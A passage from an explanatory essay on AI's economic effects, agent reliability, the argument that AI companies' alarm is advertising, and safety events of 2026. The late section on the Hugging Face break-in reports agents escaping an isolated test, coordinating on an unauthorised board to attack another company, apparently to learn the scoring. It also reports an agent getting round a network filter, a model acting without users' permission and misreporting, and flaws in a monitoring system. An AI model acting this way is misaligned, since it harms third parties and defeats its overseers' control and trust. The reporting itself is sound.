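Merged code is code that a team has accepted into the shared version of its software. AI's share of merged code therefore leaves out rejected drafts, but it doesn't measure how much more work the team gets done. For example, a team's programmers might have written 1,000 lines a week before using AI. If they still write 1,000 and AI adds 4,000, AI's share is 80 per cent and the team produces five times as much code. If they now write 200 and AI writes 800, the share is still 80 per cent but the team produces the same amount as before. The share also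 doesn't show how long people spent giving instructions and checking results, or whether anyone needed the extra code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) similarly warns that the amount of code the company's researchers produce is easy to count but hard to interpret.

Finished products are better evidence. In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

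Releases may have risen less than coding speed because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it is 36 per cent of the work, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. Coding then takes 13 per cent of the original total time, and the other 64 per cent is unchanged. The whole job takes 77 per cent as long as before, so the same team can make 30 per cent more releases. Speeding up the coding further would help less and less, because the other 64 per cent would remain even if coding were instant. The missing downloads need a separate explanation, since faster programming doesn't give customers more time to try new software.

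### Agents in the workforce

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions, such as searching, filling in forms and sending messages, to reach a goal. Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on 6 January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies", as NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* reported. Kevin Weil, then the company's chief product officer, gave examples that were easier to check, such as completing paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

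A year later the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, took for granted that the forecast had failed. There was public evidence against it by March 2025, when METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant.

Altman's wording makes the forecast hard to score, however. He said only that people "may" see the "first" agents, and one useful agent at one company would nearly satisfy that. His claim about companies' output was more substantial. By October 2026, ten months late, agents had arguably joined the workforce at OpenAI, which makes them, and the claim about output was plausible there. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the company's researchers were each running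 the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

### Tasks, reliability and adoption

Hinton judged radiology by its most visible task, reading images. Radiologists do many other things, just as programmers do more than write code, and when a machine speeds up one task, the others take up more of the day.

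Jobs also consist of long sequences of steps, and an agent that does each step well can still often fail at the whole job. METR found that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for a single step. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing twenty steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The table extends the calculation.

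| Success at each step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. Better checking can therefore help as much as better skill. An agent that notices and repairs half of its mistakes has an effective reliability of 97.5 per cent per step, which raises its chance of completing twenty steps to 60 per cent.

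In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a graph of METR's best-known time horizon has no bearing on dependable performance, because the measure requires success only half the time. But a 50 per cent success rate can be valuable when checking is quick. If a task takes a person two hours and checking the agent's attempt takes ten minutes, trying the agent first takes the person 70 minutes on average, because the check is followed by two hours' work only half the time. The saving disappears when mistakes are hard to find. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can need substantial correction.

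Firms also take time to adopt even useful tools. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported US Census figures showing that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. If that pace held, half of firms would be using it in a little under five years, though adoption seldom grows at a steady pace. The figures also don't measure how much each firm uses AI.

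Adoption has nevertheless been faster than some forecasters expected. Todd reports that most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought workers would use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. He adds that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The forecasting panels underestimated the companies' revenue, but they have a better record than the executives on the economy as a whole.

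### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton University, gave the most developed account of why effects lag in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They distinguish inventing better AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Rapid progress in methods doesn't necessarily speed up the other two.

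Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electric power. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need similar reorganisation and to spread most slowly in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence.

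They also doubt that benchmarks measure what matters at work, because benchmark problems are tidy. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks depend on one another and on other people, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

METR has started to test some of this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. The results appear in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Abilities kept growing exponentially on tasks whose answers a computer can check. But METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical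 arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can recognise one at once. Kapoor was not surprised, and said much more work was needed.

The argument is weakest in its comparison with electricity. Factory owners had to buy motors and alter buildings, whereas a firm can start using a new AI model the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that reorganising factories took longer than installing the motors. But a forecast of "decades" can also look right too easily, because every year without dramatic effects seems to support it, even years when their opponents expected none either.

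### Naam's comparison with workplace data

Until September 2026, nobody outside the AI companies could compare benchmark trends with real work. That month, OpenAI published success rates for tasks that its researchers had given to agents. Google released similar data, and OpenAI published a fuller set in its *Research acceleration* update on 18 November. The technology writer Ramez Naam had already used the September figures in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), and he made a more detailed comparison in *The Real World vs the Graphs* on 20 November.

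Naam estimated how long a task, in human working time, agents could complete 80 per cent of the time. The figure was about nine minutes at Google and, after he allowed for unclear requests and faulty tools, about 16 at OpenAI. He then calculated what benchmarks would predict, using a rule of thumb that METR's measure of this length, the 80 per cent horizon, doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. *AI 2027* projected a length more than 100 times too long.

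These numbers are striking, but if horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap amounts to about 20 months of progress. Part of the gap also comes from comparing AI with different people. METR timed generally skilled programmers and estimated that someone who knew the particular field, as OpenAI's researchers do, could be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten leaves a gap of three or four times, or seven to eight months. Naam knows about this difference but says the gap is too large for it to explain.

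More importantly, he claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon lengthened far more slowly between June and October than either projection. If he is right, the gap won't close in a few more months. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks look less discouraging. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. They therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, which means the length of task they could manage at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Agents may be improving faster at occasionally finishing long tasks than at reliably finishing short ones.

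All of these rates are imperfect measures. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Results range from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models, so a change in the mix of tasks could raise or lower the average. The rate of unaided success also understates how useful the agents are. In OpenAI's September data, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and presumably thought intervening was worthwhile.

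METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of delegation by using a controlled experiment. Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot on a task with an easily measured result, the type on which AI does best, but it shows that a better model can save people a lot of time on at least some real research work.

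### Late and then quickly

The table of steps also suggests how large effects could follow a long period of little change. On a job of 200 steps, improving an agent's reliability from 95 to 99 per cent per step raises its success rate from almost zero to 13 per cent, and few employers would care. A further improvement to 99.9 per cent raises the success rate to 82 per cent. An agent's usefulness to employers could therefore jump even if its error rate fell at a steady pace.

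Amodei described the same possibility in his 2025 interview. He said that AI makes programmers more productive while they still have to do small parts of the work, but that it will eventually take over "all those little islands" too. The lesson from electricity might then stop applying. A machine that could join a team and do a whole job would need less reorganisation than a new tool, because employers already know how to take on a worker.

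Supporters of this view expect AI research to change first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relies on METR's November finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. He stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Even if AI caused most of it, an AI company can adopt AI more easily than most workplaces, such as hospitals, because its work is already digital, its staff build the tools, and no regulator has to approve each use.

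Employment figures up to 2026 can't settle the disagreement, because people who expect slow change and people who expect sudden change later both predicted little change in 2026. AI agents' success rates at work will be more informative. If the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete four times out of five doubles every four months, it will grow from 16 minutes to eight hours by the summer of 2028. If it doubles once a year, it will reach eight hours in late 2031.

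## The argument that alarm is advertising, 2019 to 2026

Altman and Amodei, who predicted that AI would soon join the workforce and write nearly all code, have also warned that it could destroy humanity. Many critics treat the predictions and the warnings as parts of the same sales pitch. They often begin their case with a decision OpenAI made in February 2019, before it had a commercial product.

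### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI announced it with samples of its writing, including a news story, produced after ten attempts, about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. It therefore published a version about a twelfth of the full size and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

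Headlines soon called the model too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that they couldn't check its results. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. In November OpenAI released its own full model and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

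The columnist Parmy Olson writes in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that nothing came of the release except more intrigue about what OpenAI was building. Critics can also point out that OpenAI created a profit-making arm a month after the announcement and that Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. The timing suggests a link, but nobody has shown that the warning influenced Microsoft, which could judge the technology for itself.

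OpenAI's defenders reply that a nine-month delay was a small precaution when nobody knew what such models would do, and that people now use better models for much of what the company feared. Warnings that people heed usually go untested, but this one was tested once anyone could download the full model. No wave of machine-written fake news followed. OpenAI had said only that misuse could happen, so the lack of such a wave doesn't strictly refute the warning, but the danger of GPT-2 itself now looks exaggerated.

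### Criti-hype and the 2023 statement

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, to describe a fault he saw in critics of technology. In his view, many academics and journalists accepted a seller's claims about a technology's power but presented that power as a threat instead of a benefit. Critics of social media, for example, believed Facebook's boasts about influencing behaviour and then described how frightening that influence was. Such warnings supported the seller's claim that its product worked, and brought the critics attention and research funding.

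Other writers have since applied the idea to companies that warn about their own products. This changes the argument, because the critics Vinsel described were repeating claims they hadn't tested, whereas an AI company has tested its model but profits if people believe the model is powerful.

The charge became common in 2023. In March, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many researchers called for a moratorium on more powerful AI systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. So did hundreds of others, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of deep learning.

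The statement did not commit its signatories to anything. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models, so critics saw company heads comparing their products to nuclear weapons and offering to help write the rules. But in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He did not invent the worry to sell ChatGPT, though he may have had commercial reasons for repeating it in 2023.

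People who call such alarm advertising may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often no help to the others.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Talk of danger sells the product | Marketing plans that rely on it, or customers who buy more after hearing it |
| It attracts investors | Investors who pay more because of the warnings, once revenue and test results are allowed for |
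| It wins rules that burden rivals | Lobbying for rules that would cost competitors more than the company itself |
| It distracts from present harms | Less concern or law-making about those harms when talk of extinction increases |

### Selling the product

Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, makes the first claim in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026): "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". He accepts that the risks may be real but thinks a warning can also be an advertisement. Olson adds a psychological explanation. Studies since the 1940s have found that a speaker who admits weaknesses in an argument can be more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical listeners.

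The claim is most convincing when the danger is also what the customer is paying for. In January 2026, Olson writes, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. An employer could read that as a promise to cut the wage bill. Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous because it finds flaws in software, but that ability is also useful to companies that need to fix those flaws. The claim is less convincing for warnings that AI might end civilisation, since that danger gives customers no obvious reason to buy office software.

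Serazio's own research fits this distinction. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If the companies thought that doom sold subscriptions, one would expect some of it in their advertisements. Serazio could answer that buyers hear about the danger from the news instead. He also says that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. That is a claim about buyers' behaviour, so only evidence about buyers can settle it.

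Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, replies that the warnings do the opposite of what good marketing should. AI is already unpopular in the United States, and politicians have used the warnings to demand hearings and pauses just when the companies need fast growth to justify their valuations. This shows that the warnings harm the companies in some ways, but a marketing campaign can also harm the company that runs it. Kantrowitz's argument is stronger for the people he was mainly writing about, such as the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, because they don't run the companies' marketing.

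### Investors and the Anthropic listing

Serazio also argues that only an immensely powerful technology could justify the sums investors have put into AI. Gary Marcus thinks the companies are instead courting investors by appearing responsible. In The Star's June 2026 report *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, he says their talk of a possible slowdown looks like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm a public backlash. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange.) Someone who accepts both explanations can count almost any statement by the companies as marketing, whether it is frightening or reassuring.

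Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, mentions the more mundane suspicion that developing models more slowly would improve Anthropic's financial results by reducing its spending on computing.

Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026, ahead of its November listing, contained 69,800 words on risks. Meta's had 15,600, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The length is weak evidence of either fear or marketing, because American companies have to disclose risks when they sell shares, partly so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned. The quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words.

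The content was more unusual. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and an acknowledgement that people inside the company share this concern. A careful lawyer would have included that warning whatever the directors believed, since Amodei had publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. The founders' letter to shareholders is closer to advertising. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the letter describes a values-driven company founded largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

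Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share in its IPO but charged $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that they had fallen to $82.78 by 24 November.

Despite the warnings, enough investors bought shares to make the IPO the largest on record. That weakens Kantrowitz's suggestion that the warnings could hurt the companies' plans to go public, although nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them. The sale doesn't show that the warnings attracted buyers, either. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives a simpler reason to buy, a 1,300 per cent rise in revenue to $16.3 billion in the first half of the year.

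Price movements are just as hard to interpret. In early October prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They lowered their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. The prospectus came out during the same weeks, so its warnings might have contributed, but the prices don't distinguish their effect from that of the other news. The fall after the listing doesn't prove that investors had finally understood the risks, either. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study of 32 of the biggest IPOs, in which more than half of the shares lost at least 50 per cent at some point in their first year.

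The price of Anthropic's shares is almost no guide to the chance of extinction. If an investor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, she knows that her shares would then be worthless to her, but so would her government bonds and her house. The risk gives her no reason to prefer one of these to another, so it hardly changes what she will pay for the shares. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) similarly calls buying them "both perverse and sensible". Smaller disasters do affect the price, because shareholders would survive them and lose money from a lawsuit or a ban.

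The founders' own sales aren't very informative either. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold about $280 million of shares, little more than 1 per cent of an average founder's holding. The seven founders' combined stake was worth roughly $150 billion at the IPO price, or $21 billion each on average.

Now that Anthropic has a share price, researchers could run a better test by comparing its shares with those of other AI companies on the days it issues warnings. They would have to separate warnings that reveal a new ability from those that don't, since investors might welcome the ability and ignore the danger. They would also need many warnings, because a share price can move for many reasons on any one day.

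### Rules that burden rivals

David Sacks, a technology investor who was the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments. The economics are plausible, because many compliance costs are much the same for large and small companies. A safety audit costing $10 million would take 0.06 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, but half the annual revenue of a start-up that earned $20 million a year.

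Whether this happens depends on which rules companies support. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so start-ups have little to fear from it. OpenAI lobbied to soften the European Union's AI law and opposed a stricter California bill in 2024. That record supports the view that OpenAI's warnings were empty, but not the theory that the company wanted heavy rules for everyone.

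The companies have also proposed limits that they risked little by proposing. The Star reports that Anthropic suggested a worldwide suspension of frontier development, on condition that no competitor used it to get ahead. Many people consider that condition nearly impossible to meet. An insincere company could make such an offer without expecting anyone to accept it, but a sincere company worried about its rivals would attach the same condition.

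*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its public positions had drawn criticism from influential politicians. The company said it might face investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment over government contracts or staff visas. This counts somewhat against Sacks's theory, though a company can seek favourable rules and fail to get them. In the best-known of these disputes, President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so Anthropic did not lose that business because it had warned about extinction.

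### Distraction from present harms

The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), says AI companies are telling people to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, names job losses, surveillance and concentrated power as the present dangers. The philosopher Shannon Vallor is more concerned that the stories weaken people's confidence. In her 2024 book *The AI Mirror*, she argues that AI reflects human data back at its users, and that those who mistake it for a superior mind may stop trusting their own judgement.

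Bender's claim is the easiest of the four to test with an experiment. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some of their 10,800 participants in Britain and the United States read about AI destroying humanity, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

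American politics in 2026 also fits the experiment's result. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* cites CNN's finding that by August candidates had spent more than $35 million on advertisements opposing data centres. Nearly 8 per cent of video advertisements mentioned data centres, up from 1 per cent a year earlier. Voters were therefore paying more attention to land, water and electricity bills during a year of loud warnings about extinction. The experiment and the campaign figures don't rule out that the warnings might distract legislators, who have limited time and meet company executives much more often than voters do.

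The prospectus partly supports Bender's argument and partly counts against it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus says little about the risks to people other than investors. But it does mention surveillance and the concentration of wealth and power, which a company trying to hide those subjects would have left out if the law allowed.

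### Warnings from people with less to sell

Many people who warn about AI don't profit from selling it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Bengio works at the University of Montreal. In the AI Impacts surveys of 2023 and 2024, whose respondents probably included too few company researchers, the median answer put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 per cent or more. Kantrowitz points out that speaking against AI companies can also bring podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though he adds that this doesn't invalidate the warnings. Such rewards might explain why someone speaks loudly, but they don't explain well what hundreds of researchers said in surveys that didn't publish their names.

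The worry is also much older than the companies. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Neither man was selling an AI product, so the idea did not begin as marketing, though companies can still use it that way.

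Other industries have usually played down the dangers of their products. American cigarette makers said in a 1954 newspaper advertisement that they believed their products were not injurious to health. A reader commenting on Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, similarly points to fossil-fuel companies, which knew of grave risks and worked to conceal them. If frightening customers were generally profitable, more industries would probably have tried it.

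The comparison has a weakness, however, because AI companies, unlike tobacco companies, have a reason to mention danger, at least when it comes from an ability that customers want. Software that can break into a bank must be very good at programming, whereas causing cancer does not make a cigarette any better. Weapons are closer to AI in this respect, and their makers advertise how destructive they are.

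### Motive, sincerity and truth

A motive to exaggerate makes a warning less informative, but it doesn't make the warning false. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real before a company warns her about it. If the company would issue the warning 90 per cent of the time when the danger was real and 80 per cent of the time when it wasn't, her estimate should rise only to about 11 per cent. But the warning gives her no reason to lower her estimate, as people do when they hear "marketing" and conclude that the danger is imaginary. If a speaker with less to gain would give the same warning 60 per cent of the time when the danger was real and 10 per cent of the time when it wasn't, the listener's estimate should rise from 10 to 40 per cent.

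Sincerity doesn't show whether a forecast is right either. Simon seems to have believed his forecasts for 1967, and he was wrong about chess by thirty years. Kantrowitz accepts that many people in Silicon Valley honestly fear AI, but he calls their percentages guesswork. He also calls the risk "completely unquantifiable", but if so, nobody could call it negligible. Agreement among a company's staff may be weaker evidence than it seems, because people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to want to build it.

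Cal Newport argues that AI companies are in the wrong whether or not they believe their own warnings. He calls the warnings "doom trolling" and imagines Ford announcing that its trucks may burst into flames but that it can't stop making them while less cautious manufacturers exist. He thinks sincere companies should stop building AI and try to stop everyone else, while insincere ones are profiting from the anxiety of millions. A sincere company might instead think that stopping alone would leave the work to more reckless rivals. Its shareholders have a financial reason to believe this, but it could still be true. Newport's argument is about how the companies should behave, and their warnings could be correct even if the companies are hypocritical.

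Critics of the alarm and companies that dismiss it have interests too. Sacks invests in technology companies, which generally prefer lighter regulation. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta when its freely downloadable models competed with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and he has since founded a company based on a different approach to AI. Nvidia sells chips that would go unsold if data centre construction paused, and its head, Jensen Huang, strongly advocates downloadable models. Marcus and Newport have readers who come to them for scepticism. Like Amodei's interests, these don't prove error, but anyone who discounts his alarm because Anthropic sells AI should also discount reassurance from a company that sells the chips.

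## The warnings of 2026 and what outsiders could confirm

Several of the warnings of 2026 were about particular models and events, so outsiders could check at least parts of them, regardless of the speakers' motives. How much they could check depended largely on what the companies agreed to show them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

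The restriction cost Anthropic revenue from other customers. It also brought publicity, as the delayed release of GPT-2 had for OpenAI. A company short of computing power might have had to ration a large model anyway.

Critics complained that Anthropic had not published false-positive rates, which would show how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. Suppose one tool reports 1,000 flaws and another reports 20,000, and 900 of each are real. Both makers can truthfully advertise 900 flaws, but users of the second tool have to examine 19,100 false alarms instead of 100. At an hour each, that would take one person more than nine years of full-time work. False alarms matter less to an attacker, who can try each supposed flaw and keep the ones that work. A high rate would therefore make Mythos less useful for repairs but not much less dangerous. Outsiders couldn't inspect most of the flaws,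 because publishing a flaw before someone has repaired it helps attackers.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos directly by having it attack a simulated company network. The attack took 32 steps, and the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If every step were equally hard and the model could not recover from a mistake, that result would require about 96 per cent reliability at each step. With only ten attempts, however, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent.

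The simulated network was also easier to attack than a well-defended real one. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. An attacker who succeeds 30 per cent of the time and can try five times will get in at least once 83 per cent of the time, but a real security team might notice the first failure and block the rest. The institute confirmed that Mythos had a serious ability, since it could sometimes carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network. The test did not show how many flaws the model had found or how it would do against good defenders.

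### The break-in at Hugging Face

The next warning came from Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. On 16 July it disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

This is hard to call advertising, since OpenAI had to admit that it had lost control of a test and harmed another company. A Senate investigation followed. OpenAI also let outsiders examine what had happened. METR published its findings on 26 August and took no payment for the work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR's investigators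 thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

That conclusion about motive is less certain than the break-in. An agent's messages and written reasoning are useful evidence, but they may leave out part of what caused its behaviour. The incident shows that a large group of agents can get out of a leading company's test environment, work together and harm a third party without permission. It doesn't show that agents doing office work would attack anyone, because OpenAI had set these agents a hacking task.

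Outsiders have confirmed less about the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in the version that existed up to 21 July. OpenAI has since claimed that it patched those affecting its working systems. METR had not verified this, according to a summary accompanying Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

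### Pauses and a shelved release

After the break-in, the companies stopped some of their own work, which costs more than issuing a statement:

- On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on hold until 28 August.
- On 31 August Anthropic reported that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
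- In late September OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got round a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot.
- On 28 September the press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that sometimes acted without users' permission.

Pauses leave expensive computers idle or doing less valuable work, and they give rivals time. While OpenAI was holding back its next model, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. But OpenAI could still sell its existing models, and by late November it had released Astra 6.2, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter. The shelved launch therefore seems to have delayed the next model by only weeks.

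The companies could also have paused for reasons other than fear of extinction. An agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its actions is a faulty product, and customers would complain about it. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm's computers also has legal reasons to stop similar work until it has fixed the problem. The pauses still support the companies' narrower claim that they lacked adequate control over their newest agents, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone expected a catastrophe.

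The public could see that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't launch in October, but not whether the training runs had stopped. Outsiders also know little about how companies divide their computing power. METR planned to check how much of Anthropic's computing power went to safety and how much to making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, with faster growth after the Hugging Face incident. That would be a substantial commitment of staff time, but the figure comes from the company's own records.

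### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Both companies also warned that AI was beginning to speed up AI research. If it is, each model helps its makers build the next one sooner, and everyone else has less time to test it. The claim also suggests to investors that better products are coming, so evidence from outside the companies is especially useful.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings, and outsiders would need its internal records to repeat them. The index measures who directs the work, not how much faster it goes.

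Researchers' enthusiasm is another weak measure. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. But people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster.

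In February 2026, METR reported newer results suggesting that AI now sped programmers up. Programmers from the first experiment took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the gain could be much higher for the programmers and tasks missing from the experiment, because the people who benefited most from AI were less likely to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without it.

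Anthropic has set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) In February the company argued in a report that the risks from automated research were low, but METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this. One problem was that a staff survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

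Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR later read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic's private central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

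METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the warning threshold.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

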